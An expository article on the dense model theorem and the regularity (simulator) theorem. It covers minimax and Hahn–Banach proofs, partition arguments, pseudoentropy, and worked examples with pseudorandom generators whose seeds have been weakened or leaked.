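The function $f$ depends only on $x$, so it can serve as a tester. If the class $F$ contains every tester that arises this way, the $k$ replacements change the total by at most $k\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ well below $c/k$ leaves the primes with a positive share of progressions, and those with gap $u=0$ contribute almost nothing. The real proof is harder because $d$ is unbounded, so $f$ may be unbounded too. Green and Tao control $f$ by applying Cauchy–Schwarz repeatedly and using the pseudorandomness of $R$.

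A larger class of testers makes the counting easier but requires more of $R$. Green and Tao use the Gowers uniformity norms, which measure how far a function is from behaving like noise when one counts progressions. *An arithmetic transference proof of a relative Szemerédi theorem* (2013) uses a weaker notion of closeness, similar to counting edges across cuts in a graph, and compensates with a stronger counting lemma. *The Green-Tao theorem* (2014), an exposition, also divides the proof into a dense model theorem and a counting lemma. *Narrower arithmetic progressions in the primes* (2026) applies the dense model theorem to testers that average products of $k-1$ bounded functions.

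### The general statement

The dense model theorem concerns distributions on a domain $X$, which need not consist of integers. Here $U$ denotes the uniform distribution on $X$, and $\mathbb{E}_D[f]$ denotes the average of $f$ under a distribution $D$. A distribution $R$ is *ε′-pseudorandom* for a class of testers if it is ε′-indistinguishable from $U$ for that class. The theorem states that if $R$ is sufficiently pseudorandom and $D$ is δ-dense in $R$, then $D$ has a *dense model*, a distribution $M$ that is δ-dense in $U$ and ε-indistinguishable from $D$.

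Reingold and colleagues prove the contrapositive. Suppose that $D$ is δ-dense in $R$ and that every δ-dense $M$ fails as a model, so that for each $M$ some $f\in F$ has

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\mathbb{E}_M[f]\,\bigr|\;\ge\;\varepsilon .$$

Then there are $k=O\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon\delta)/\varepsilon^2\bigr)$ testers $f_1,\dots,f_k$ in $F$, signs $a_i=\pm1$ and a threshold $t$ such that the function

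$$h(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i a_i f_i(x)\ge t$$

tells $R$ from the uniform distribution with advantage $\Omega(\varepsilon\delta)$, that is, at least a constant times $\varepsilon\delta$. So if $R$ fools all threshold votes of this size, a dense model exists.

It would not be enough for $R$ to fool the individual testers. Take four inputs and two new testers.

| Input | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Average of the two |
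|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| c | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $R$ be uniform on {a, d}, and let $D$ always produce a, which makes it ½-dense in $R$. Each tester averages ½ on $R$ and ½ on the whole domain, so $R$ is perfectly pseudorandom for both. But $D$ has no good dense model, because both testers average 1 on $D$ and cannot both average close to 1 on a ½-dense $M$. Such an $M$ assigns probability at most ½ to a, so the two averages on $M$ add up to at most 1½, and at least one tester's average differs by ¼ or more between $D$ and $M$. A vote that requires both testers to answer 1 distinguishes $R$ from the whole domain, since it accepts half of $R$ and only a quarter of the domain.

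### The proof

It is natural to try using the tester that defeats a model $M$ against $R$ itself. By the density identity, $R$ is a mixture of $D$ with weight $\delta$ and some remainder $D'$, while $U$ is a mixture of $M$ with weight $\delta$ and some remainder $M'$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_R[f]-\mathbb{E}_U[f]=\delta\bigl(\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\mathbb{E}_M[f]\bigr)+(1-\delta)\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{D'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{M'}[f]\bigr).$$

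If $f$ scores $D$ higher than $M$ by $\varepsilon$, the part with weight $\delta$ contributes at least $\delta\varepsilon$. But the remainders could cancel this if $f$ scores $M'$ higher than $D'$. To prevent that, we want $M$ to contain the inputs that $f$ scores highest, leaving only low scores for $M'$.

This reasoning is circular, because $f$ depends on $M$. In the example, if $M$ is uniform on {a, b}, tester $f_2$ defeats it. If we move $M$ to {a, c}, the inputs $f_2$ scores highest, then $M$ passes $f_2$, but $f_1$ defeats it.

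The minimax theorem breaks the circle. One player picks a tester $f$ from $F$ or the complement $1-f$ of one, which removes the need for absolute values. The other picks a δ-dense distribution $M$ and pays $\mathbb{E}_D[f]-\mathbb{E}_M[f]$. As in Nisan's game, randomizing gives the second player nothing new. By assumption, some tester earns at least $\varepsilon$ against each $M$. There is therefore a single mixture of testers, with average score $\bar f(x)$ on input $x$, such that

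$$\mathbb{E}_D[\bar f]-\mathbb{E}_M[\bar f]\;\ge\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every δ-dense } M .$$

In the example, the equal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ averages 1 on $D$ and at most ¾ on any ½-dense $M$.

$\bar f$ no longer depends on $M$, so we can choose $M$ to suit it. Let $S$ be the $\delta|X|$ inputs with the highest values of $\bar f$, and let $M$ be uniform on $S$. This doesn't entirely prevent cancellation. In the example, $S$ is {a, b} (or {a, c}, since b and c tie), and $\bar f$ averages ½ on both $R$ and the whole domain. On $R$, the low score of d exactly offsets the high score of a.

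A threshold removes the offset by ignoring how low the low scores are. The average of a function with values between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the function is at least $t$. Since $\bar f$ averages at least $\varepsilon$ more on $D$ than on $S$, some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr_D[\bar f\ge t]\;\ge\;\Pr_S\bigl[\bar f\ge t-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigr]+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

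If this failed for every $t$ between $\varepsilon/2$ and 1, integrating would give a difference in averages below $\varepsilon$.

Write $q$ for the probability under $S$ on the right-hand side. It is less than 1, so some input in $S$ scores below $t-\varepsilon/2$. Every input outside $S$ then scores below that too, because $S$ contains the highest scores. All inputs that reach $t-\varepsilon/2$ therefore lie in $S$, and they make up exactly a fraction $\delta q$ of the domain. Since $D$ is a $\delta$ share of $R$,

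$$\Pr_R[\bar f\ge t]\;\ge\;\delta\,\Pr_D[\bar f\ge t]\;\ge\;\delta q+\tfrac{\delta\varepsilon}{2}.$$

So comparing $\bar f$ with a threshold $t$ distinguishes $R$ from $U$. The margin is $\varepsilon/2$, because $\bar f$ must reach $t$ on samples from $R$, while the bound for $U$ holds even at $t-\varepsilon/2$. In the example, a threshold of 1 accepts half of $R$ and a quarter of the domain.

As in Nisan's proof, the last step is to replace the mixture with a sample from it. Draw $k$ testers independently, and let $h(x)=1$ when their average on $x$ is at least $t-\varepsilon/4$. For an input with $\bar f(x)\ge t$, the sample average falls short with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$. The same bound limits the chance that an input with $\bar f(x)<t-\varepsilon/2$ passes. Taking

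$$k=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

makes both probabilities at most $\varepsilon\delta/8$. Averaged over the draws, $h$ then accepts $R$ more often than $U$ by at least $\varepsilon\delta/2-2\cdot\varepsilon\delta/8=\varepsilon\delta/4$. Some particular draw does at least that well, which proves the theorem. Reingold and colleagues give the same gap of $\varepsilon\delta/4$ in their slides.

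The proof uses $R$ only to show that $\Pr_R$ is at least $\delta\Pr_D$. We can therefore drop $R$ and assume directly that, for every threshold vote $h$, $\delta\Pr_D[h=1]$ exceeds $\Pr_U[h=1]$ by at most a small error. Casacuberta and colleagues state the theorem for such *pseudodense* sets, which look δ-dense to the testers but may not be, and also obtain calibrated versions. Like Nisan's argument, this proof shows that the distribution exists without constructing it, though one can construct a model from a simulator.

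### Beside Nisan's proof

The parallel is easiest to see when both proofs run by contradiction.

| Stage | Hard-core lemma | Dense model theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | On each δ-dense distribution, some circuit predicts $g$ | Some tester tells each δ-dense distribution from $D$ |
| After the exchange | One mixture of circuits predicts $g$ on all of them | One mixture of testers tells all of them from $D$ |
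| Distribution chosen | Inputs where the mixture is least often right | Inputs that the mixture scores highest |
| After sampling | A small vote is right on more than a $1-\delta$ fraction of inputs | A small vote tells $R$ from $U$ |
| Contradicts | Hardness of $g$ | Pseudorandomness of $R$ |

In both proofs, the chosen distribution is the worst case for the mixture. In the dense model theorem, the payoff subtracts the model's score, so the worst-case model is the one with the highest score. The number of votes is also of the same order in both proofs. The dense model theorem loses an extra factor of $\delta$ in advantage because the vote must detect a discrepancy in $R$ that may lie entirely within $D$'s share.

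### Gowers's version

Gowers (2008), in *Decompositions, approximate structure, transference, and the Hahn-Banach theorem*, works with functions instead of distributions. Let $r(x)$ be $|X|$ times the probability of $x$ under $R$, and let $d(x)$ be $\delta|X|$ times its probability under $D$. Density then means that $d(x)\le r(x)$ everywhere. A model is a function $m$ with $0\le m\le 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small allowance, such that every tester's correlation with $d-m$ is at most $\varepsilon$. (Because $d$ includes a factor of $\delta$, an error of $\varepsilon$ on this scale is an error of $\varepsilon/\delta$ between distributions.)

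Consider all functions of the form $m+e$, where $m$ obeys the bounds and $e$ is an error with which no tester correlates by more than $\varepsilon$. They form a convex set. If $d$ has no model, it lies outside this set. The Hahn–Banach theorem, in finite dimensions, then gives a hyperplane that separates $d$ from the set. In other words, there is a function $\varphi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[d\varphi]>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[(m+e)\varphi]\le 1\ \text{ for all such } m \text{ and } e .$$

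Setting $m=0$ shows that $\varphi$ has only limited correlation with errors that the testers do not detect, so $\varphi$ must be a combination of testers whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most $1/\varepsilon$. Up to scale, $\varphi$ is therefore an average of testers and their negatives, like $\bar f$.

Now set $e=0$. The $m$ that correlates best with $\varphi$ is as large as possible where $\varphi$ is positive and zero elsewhere. With $\varphi_+=\max(0,\varphi)$, this gives $\mathbb{E}[\varphi_+]\le 1-\gamma$. But $d\le r$, so

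$$\mathbb{E}[r\varphi_+]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[d\varphi_+]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[d\varphi]\;>\;1 .$$

The function $\varphi_+$ therefore averages at least $\gamma$ more under $R$ than under the uniform distribution.

The two proofs use the same duality. The minimax theorem follows from separating a point from a convex set, as in the closest-point argument for Nisan's game. The coordinates of the separating direction, which became probabilities on sets of inputs in that argument, become weights on testers here. The proofs then treat the scores differently. Gowers applies $\varphi_+$, which rises continuously from zero, while Reingold and colleagues apply a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1. *New Proofs of the Green–Tao–Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* points out that this jump is why the threshold proof has to leave a gap around $t$.

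Gowers wrote that the new argument could replace two sections of Green and Tao's paper. Conlon and Gowers later used the same separating-hyperplane argument for random graphs. Suppose a random graph keeps each possible edge with probability $p$, where $p$ is small but not too small. Then, typically, every subgraph $G$ of it has a dense model on the same vertices, such that $G$ has $p$ times as many edges as the model and $p^3$ times as many triangles, up to a small error. *Simplified dense model theorem for random discrete structures* (Nenadov, 2026) proves a result of this kind without a separating hyperplane. The proof reconstructs a model from small samples, called fingerprints, so there are few enough possible models to check them all with one probability estimate. Nenadov reports that ChatGPT Astra suggested the notion of a model that makes this proof work.

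### Partitions and their cost

Green and Tao's original proof builds the model by repeatedly dividing the domain into blocks, and *The primes contain arbitrarily long polynomial progressions*, by Tao and Ziegler, puts the argument in a general form. The proof starts with the whole domain as one block. The model gives each block the same total probability as $D$ does but spreads it evenly inside the block. If some tester distinguishes $D$ from the model, the proof splits every block according to that tester's outputs. Each split makes the density of $D$ measurably more uneven between blocks, and the pseudorandomness of $R$ limits how uneven it can become, so the process stops after a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

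The loss comes from the number of blocks. After $k$ splits by yes/no testers there can be $2^k$ blocks, one for each pattern of answers. The function that exposes $R$ may accept any collection of them, so it is an arbitrary function of $k$ bits and can need a circuit of size exponential in $k$. For $k=100$ that is about $10^{28}$ gates, while a threshold vote on 100 bits needs only a few hundred. Reingold and colleagues stress that this matters in cryptography, where $1/\varepsilon$ typically grows as a polynomial in the input length. An exponential loss in $1/\varepsilon$ makes the theorem useless for circuits of polynomial size, whereas a polynomial loss is acceptable.

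For the primes, the duality proof is simpler, but its quantitative loss is no smaller. Number theorists can check that $R$ fools products of their testers, but not that it fools arbitrary votes, so the proof has to approximate the threshold by a polynomial in $\bar f$, whose terms are averages of products of testers. The polynomial's coefficients can be exponentially large in a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so the product that $R$ fails to fool may have only an exponentially small advantage. This loss doesn't matter for proving that progressions exist, since $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ stay fixed while $N$ grows.

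The exponential loss does matter for how sparse a set of primes can be and still be guaranteed to contain progressions. The available sets $R$ are pseudorandom only to within about a small power of $1/\log N$, so after an exponential loss the error in the model is a power of $1/\log\log N$. Teräväinen and Wang prove a dense model theorem that reduces this error to $\exp(-(\log\log N)^{c})$ for some $c>0$. They use a partition argument and choose the splits with a recent theorem that finds a well-structured function correlated with any function of large Gowers norm. As a result, for $k\ge5$, a set of primes up to $N$ with no $k$-term progression contains at most about an $\exp(-(\log\log\log N)^{c_k})$ fraction of the primes up to $N$. Partition arguments therefore do not always give worse bounds when the testers have enough structure. Teräväinen and Wang also need only closeness in one Gowers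 norm, plus a mild size bound on $R$. In 2008 Gowers listed as an open question whether closeness in a single such norm could suffice.

### Pseudoentropy

Cryptographers read the theorem as a statement about randomness. The *min-entropy* of a distribution is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of its most likely outcome. A distribution on $n$-bit strings has min-entropy at least $n-t$ exactly when it is $2^{-t}$-dense in the uniform distribution, since both conditions mean that no string has probability above $2^{t}/2^n$. A distribution has *pseudoentropy* at least $n-t$ if bounded testers cannot distinguish it from some distribution with min-entropy at least $n-t$. By the dense model theorem, a $2^{-t}$-dense part of a sufficiently pseudorandom distribution has pseudoentropy at least $n-t$, even if its true entropy is much smaller.

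The converse is easy. If $D$ is ε-indistinguishable from a δ-dense $M$, the uniform distribution is a mixture of $M$ with weight $\delta$ and a remainder $M'$. Replacing $M$ by $D$ in this mixture gives a distribution in which $D$ is δ-dense, and changes no tester's average by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. So having pseudoentropy $n-t$ and being a $2^{-t}$-dense part of a pseudorandom distribution are the same property, up to changes in the parameters. The property is useful because a randomness extractor, which turns high min-entropy into nearly uniform bits, also works on a distribution that only appears to have that entropy. *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (2020) notes that the output is then pseudorandom.

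*Metric pseudoentropy* is a weaker notion that reverses the quantifiers. For each tester, there must be some high-entropy distribution that the tester cannot tell from $D$, but the distribution may depend on the tester. Metric pseudoentropy is easier to work with, and *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (2015) explains that it can be converted to the ordinary kind with some loss in circuit size and advantage. The standard conversion again uses the minimax exchange.

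### A generator with a weakened seed

A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches a random seed of $m$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that looks uniform to bounded testers. Suppose an attacker tampers with the seed, and we know only that its min-entropy is still at least $m-10$. The attacker may have fixed ten bits, for example, or made some seeds up to 1,024 times more likely than under the uniform distribution. The tampered seed distribution is δ-dense in the uniform one with $\delta=1/1024$. Applying $G$ preserves density, so the resulting output is δ-dense in $R$, the output of $G$ on a uniform seed.

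The damaged output may no longer be pseudorandom, since fixing ten seed bits could, for instance, fix the first ten output bits. But we can ask for a model with min-entropy $n-10$ that no circuit of size $s$ tells from it with advantage above $\varepsilon=0.01$. With these numbers, the formula for $k$ gives a vote of about 1.1 million circuits, and the vote's advantage is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\delta}{4}=\frac{0.01}{4\cdot1024}\approx 2.4\times10^{-6}.$$

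A good model therefore exists if the undamaged generator fools circuits somewhat more than a million times larger than $s$ to within $2.4\times10^{-6}$, a tolerance about 4,000 times stricter than the accuracy we asked for. Each further bit the seed loses halves the permitted error but adds only about 55,000 circuits to the vote.

Most of this strictness is unavoidable. A very good generator can be altered to output only zeros whenever the first 16 bits of the seed are zero. This changes its output with probability $2^{-16}$, so the altered generator is still pseudorandom to within about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. If the attacker sets the first ten seed bits to zero, the all-zero output appears with probability about $1/64$. A model with min-entropy $n-10$ produces that string with probability at most $2^{10-n}$, which is negligible for long outputs. A tester that recognizes the all-zero string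 thus has an advantage of more than 0.01 against every such model. A generator error of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ is therefore too large, though $2.4\times10^{-6}$ is small enough.

### When nothing survives

If the generator instead outputs zeros whenever the first ten seed bits are zero, its output on a random seed changes with probability only $1/1024$. But an attacker who sets those ten bits to zero gets a constant output, which has no entropy, real or apparent. Pseudorandomness to within 0.001 therefore doesn't guarantee that any entropy remains, real or apparent, after a loss of ten bits.

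The same construction works for any number $t$ of lost bits. If $2^{-t}$ is smaller than the generator's pseudorandomness error, testers may not detect what happens on a $2^{-t}$ fraction of seeds, and an attacker can restrict the seed to those. Cryptographers usually assume that the error is *negligible*, meaning smaller than 1 over any polynomial in $n$ for large $n$, but they assume no specific bound. The theorem then covers losses of $O(\log n)$ bits, for which $\delta$ is at least 1 over some polynomial. When $\delta$ is negligible, the assumption does not rule out a constant output.

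The same limit applies to leaked information. If someone learns a fact about the seed that had probability $p$, the output given that fact is $p$-dense in the normal output, so by the theorem it still has pseudoentropy $n-\log_2(1/p)$ as long as $p$ is not negligible. This leads to a leakage chain rule, under which a leak of $\ell$ bits reduces pseudoentropy by at most $\ell$ bits. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) credits the rule to Reingold and colleagues among others, and adds that when there have been earlier leaks, it holds only for a relaxed definition of pseudoentropy. The rule fails for long leaks. If the whole seed leaks, anyone can compute the output exactly, so no pseudoentropy remains, even though the output may be far longer than the seed.

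## The regularity theorem: building a simulator step by step

The minimax proofs show that a hard-core distribution or a dense model exists, but they don't construct one. In 2009 Trevisan and colleagues published a more concrete theorem. For any target, however complicated, it combines a small number of testers into a function that no tester in the class can distinguish from the target. The hard-core lemma and the dense model theorem both follow from it, as does a well-known approximation theorem for large graphs. One of its two proofs is a short loop that can be run by hand.

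### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\mu$ be any distribution on the domain $X$, let $g$ be any function from $X$ to $[0,1]$, and let $F$ be a class of testers with values in $[0,1]$. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a *simulator* $h$, also with values in $[0,1]$ and with the same average as $g$, that is ε-indistinguishable from $g$, meaning that no tester's correlation with $h$ differs from its correlation with $g$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The complexity of $h$ relative to $F$ is the number of testers used in $h$ plus the number of operations that combine them (sums, products, multiplications by a constant and comparisons with a threshold). It is at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and the bound does not depend on the size of the domain or the complexity of $g$. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives a simulator that is a circuit of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ when $F$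 consists of all circuits of size $s$.

The simulator can differ from $g$ on every input. Suppose we choose $g$ by tossing a fair coin for each of the $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits. Almost certainly, no circuit of realistic size predicts $g$ noticeably better than guessing. The constant function $h=\tfrac12$ is then a valid simulator, although it is off by ½ on every input. A theorem guaranteeing that some small circuit agrees with $g$ on much more than half the inputs would be false for this $g$.

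If fractional values again stand for probabilities of answering 1, as Casacuberta and colleagues read them, the theorem also covers judges who see answers as well as inputs. Suppose a judge $A$ receives a random input $x$ together with an answer $y$, which comes either from $g$ or from $h$. The judge's chances of accepting in the two cases differ by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f_A(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\bigr],\qquad f_A(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0).$$

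If $h$ passes the test $f_A$, the judge therefore has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ in telling simulated answers from real ones. Researchers in algorithmic fairness independently arrived at the same condition. They call a predictor *multiaccurate* if its predictions are right on average within every group on a given list. The groups serve as the testers.

The name "regularity" comes from graph theory. As Hu and Vadhan (2025) explain in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, regularity lemmas for graphs show that every graph is indistinguishable, in some sense, from one with a short description. In additive combinatorics, the regularity theorem would be stated as a decomposition $g=h+(g-h)$ into a structured part $h$ and a remainder $g-h$ that has almost no correlation with any tester.

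### The loop and its energy

We rescale $g$, $h$ and the testers to take values between −1 and +1, which makes the proof easier to follow. Since $g$ and $h$ have the same average, rescaling only multiplies the error by 4. We also add the negative of every tester to $F$, which lets us drop the absolute value.

Start with $h_0=0$. At each stage, look for a tester $f$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\,(g(x)-h_t(x))\bigr]>\varepsilon .$$

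If there is one, we set $h_{t+1}=h_t+\varepsilon f$ and continue. We stop when there is none, so the final function passes every test. We only have to show that the loop ends soon.

We can do this by tracking the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(g-h_t)^2]$, which Trevisan and colleagues call the energy. One step changes it by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-h_t)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-h_t-\varepsilon f)^2\bigr]
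=2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f\,(g-h_t)\bigr]-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]\;>\;2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2 .$$

The energy starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, so the loop takes at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, it uses at most 400 testers, for any target on any domain. The resulting simulator is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the testers used.

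A step of length $\eta$ lowers the energy by at least $2\eta\varepsilon-\eta^2$, which is largest at $\eta=\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is the natural step length. A later step may make $h$ fail a test it had already passed. The loop may then use the same tester again, which is harmless because the energy still falls. Trevisan and colleagues modelled the argument on one in Frieze and Kannan's *Quick Approximation to Matrices and Applications* (1999).

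The loop gives an explicit formula for $h$ but isn't necessarily a fast algorithm. Casacuberta and colleagues distinguish the complexity of evaluating $h$, which the theorem bounds, from the complexity of learning it from examples. Each pass searches $F$ for a tester that correlates with the current error. If $F$ contains all circuits of size $s$, the number of candidates is exponential in $s$. Learning $h$ may be hard even when $g$ is easy to compute.

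### Four inputs, two steps

In the four-input example, testers $f_1$ and $f_2$ are wrong only on c and d, respectively. On the new scale, with $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, the loop runs as follows.

| | a | b | c | d | Correlation of $f_1$ with the error | Correlation of $f_2$ with the error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | | | |
| $f_1$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | | | |
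| $f_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| $h_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| $h_1=h_0+\tfrac14 f_1$ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ | ½ | 13/16 |
| $h_2=h_1+\tfrac14 f_2$ | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 10/16 |

After two steps neither correlation exceeds ¼, so the loop stops. The energy fell by 3/16 at each step, three times the guaranteed minimum of 1/16. The general bound on the number of steps is 16.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the loop takes 98 steps, 49 with each tester, well under the bound of 10,000. The simulator ends at 0.98, −0.98, 0, 0. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks further, it approaches 1, −1, 0, 0, which on the old scale is the function 1, 0, ½, ½ that passed both tests perfectly earlier. The energy never falls below ½, because no combination of the two testers separates c from d.

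How good is $h$ as a prediction of $g$? For a target with values ±1, Trevisan and colleagues prove that it is within about a factor of two of the best tester:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f-g|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|h-g|-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\qquad\text{for every } f\in F .$$

The proof starts from $\mathbb{E}|f-g|=1-\mathbb{E}[fg]$ and splits $fg$ into $\tfrac12 f(g-h)$ and $\tfrac12 f(g+h)$. The average of $\tfrac12 f(g-h)$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ by indistinguishability. The average of $\tfrac12 f(g+h)$ is at most $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|g+h|$, which equals $1-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|g-h|$ because $|g+h|+|g-h|=2$. (The paper's introduction prints the inequality in the wrong direction, but the lemma is correct.) In the example, $h_2$ has a mean error of ¾, so no tester can have a mean error below ¼. Both testers have a mean error of ½.

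### Keeping the simulator in range

The sum of testers can leave the interval from −1 to +1. After $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps of length $\varepsilon$, it could reach $1/\varepsilon$. An $h$ with values outside the interval no longer gives probabilities, and it may also be a much worse simulator than one that stays within it.

The three testers that are never wrong together show how. To keep the numbers simple, let $g$ be +1 on all four inputs, and let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be −1 only on a, only on b and only on c. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the loop approaches

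$$\tfrac12(f_1+f_2+f_3)=\bigl(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 1\tfrac12\bigr).$$

All three testers have zero correlation with the error, yet $h$ is off by ½ on every input. It passes because the excess on d makes up for the shortfalls on a, b and c. A function that stays in range has no excess to offer, since $g$ is already at the maximum. The three testers add up to at least 1 on every input, so for any simulator in range

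$$\mathbb{E}[g-h]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_1+f_2+f_3)(g-h)\bigr]\;\le\;3\varepsilon .$$

A bounded simulator therefore has to be close to $g$ itself. We should want this, because the majority vote of the three testers computes $g$ exactly. Deriving the hard-core lemma also requires a bounded $h$.

The obvious repair is to keep a running total $s_t$ of the steps and let $h_t$ be that total cut off at −1 and +1, but this leaves a gap in the energy argument. Suppose the total at some input is 1.5, the target there is 0, and the next step lowers the total to 1.25. Then $h$ equals 1 both before and after the step, so the squared error at that input does not change and the step seems wasted.

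Trevisan and colleagues close the gap by adding an *overflow* term to the energy, which at each input becomes

$$\varphi(s)=(g-h)^2+2\,(h-s)(g-h),\qquad h=s\text{ cut off at }\pm1 .$$

The overflow $(h-s)(g-h)$ is never negative, because both factors are negative or zero when the total is above 1, and both are positive or zero when it is below −1. In the case just described, $\varphi$ falls from 2 to 1.5, so the step does count as progress.

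They verify by algebra and a short case analysis that the new energy also falls by at least $\varepsilon^2$ per step. The shape of $\varphi$ gives a quicker reason. Between −1 and +1 it is the parabola $(g-s)^2$, and outside that range it continues along the parabola's tangent lines. Its slope is $2(h-g)$ everywhere, and the slope never changes faster than that of the parabola. Therefore

$$\varphi(s+\varepsilon f)\;\le\;\varphi(s)-2\varepsilon f\,(g-h)+\varepsilon^2 f^2 .$$

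Averaging over the inputs gives the same drop as before, so the bound of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps still holds. Adding the constant function 1 to the testers brings the averages of $h$ and $g$ within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Mixing a small amount of the constant +1 or −1 into $h$ then makes the averages equal and increases the error by order $\varepsilon$.

There are other ways to handle the cut-off. An earlier version of Trevisan and colleagues' paper, released in 2008, pairs upward steps with downward ones at each input and obtains a bound of $8/\varepsilon^2$. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala cut off $h$ itself after every step, instead of keeping a separate total. Since $g$ lies within the range, this never moves $h$ further from $g$, so the original energy argument works with no extra term. On the 0-to-1 scale, starting at ½, they need at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ steps, even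 after allowing for rounding. The drawback is that the formula nests each cut-off inside the next. One application in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) needs a single cut-off around a plain sum, which they obtain with fewer than $2/\varepsilon^2$ testers, each with weight $\varepsilon/2$.

### The proof by duality

Trevisan and colleagues also prove the theorem with Nisan's minimax argument. One player chooses a simulator $h$ from the set $H$ of bounded functions that have the same average as $g$ and complexity at most about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. The other player chooses $f$, which is a tester or its negative, and scores $\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]$. By the minimax theorem, either some mixture of simulators keeps the expected score at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every $f$, or some mixture of testers and their negatives, with average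 $\bar f$, scores more than $\varepsilon/2$ against every simulator in $H$.

The mixture of testers cannot exist, because a simulator that may depend on $\bar f$ can easily defeat it. By the sampling argument from Nisan's proof, an average of $O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)$ testers is close to $\bar f$ on most inputs. Round this average to multiples of $\varepsilon/10$ and call the result $\hat f$. It takes only about $20/\varepsilon$ different values, so it divides the domain into that many *level sets*, on each of which it is constant. Now let $h(x)$ be the average of $g$ over the level set that contains $x$. On each level set $g$ and $h$ have the same total and $\hat f$ is constant, so

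$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat f\,g\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat f\,h\bigr] .$$

The rounded average $\hat f$ has advantage exactly zero against this $h$. But sampling and rounding together reduce the advantage by at most $4\varepsilon/10$, so $\hat f$ should still have advantage more than $\varepsilon/10$, a contradiction. Computing $h$ only requires evaluating the sampled testers and looking up a value in a table with one entry per level set, so $h$ belongs to $H$.

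In the four-input example, the equal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ has values 1, −1, 0, 0. Its level sets are {a}, {b} and {c, d}, and averaging $g$ over them gives 1, −1, 0, 0 again, which is the function the loop approached. In general, this step only requires that one known $\bar f$ fail to distinguish $h$ from $g$, and other testers may still distinguish them.

That leaves the mixture of simulators, which may involve a huge number of functions. An average of $O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)$ simulators drawn from it is again close to the mixture on most inputs and raises the error only to $3\varepsilon/5$. Each of these simulators already has complexity of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, so the final one has complexity of order

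$$\frac{(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the loop. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the main factors are 160,000 and 400. The duality proof also gives no procedure for finding its mixtures, so for this theorem the loop is better on both counts. What the duality proof adds is the link to Nisan's argument. The simulator player, like Nisan's distribution player, has an easy reply when moving second, and the minimax theorem turns this into a good first move.

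### Simulating a distribution, or a leak

The title of the paper by Trevisan and colleagues refers to a direct application. Let $D$ be a distribution on $n$-bit strings with min-entropy at least $n-k$, so that no string has probability above $2^{k-n}$. It may be impossible to sample from $D$ efficiently. We scale the probabilities up to $g(x)=2^{n-k}D(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and build a simulator $h$ with error $\varepsilon\cdot2^{-k}$. Scaling $h$ back down gives a distribution $M$, because $h$ and $g$ have the same average. $M$ has min-entropy at least $n-k$ because $h$ never exceeds 1, and no circuit of size $s$ distinguishes $M$ from $D$ with advantage above $\varepsilon$.

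Sampling from $M$ is easy when $k$ is small. The sampler picks a random string $x$, keeps it with probability $h(x)$, and otherwise tries again, which takes about $2^k$ attempts on average. It is a circuit of size $s$ times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^k$. Elad Verbin pointed out that the result would be trivial without the entropy condition, because one could draw a moderately long list of samples from $D$, build it into a circuit, and output a random entry. The output would fool small circuits but have very little entropy.

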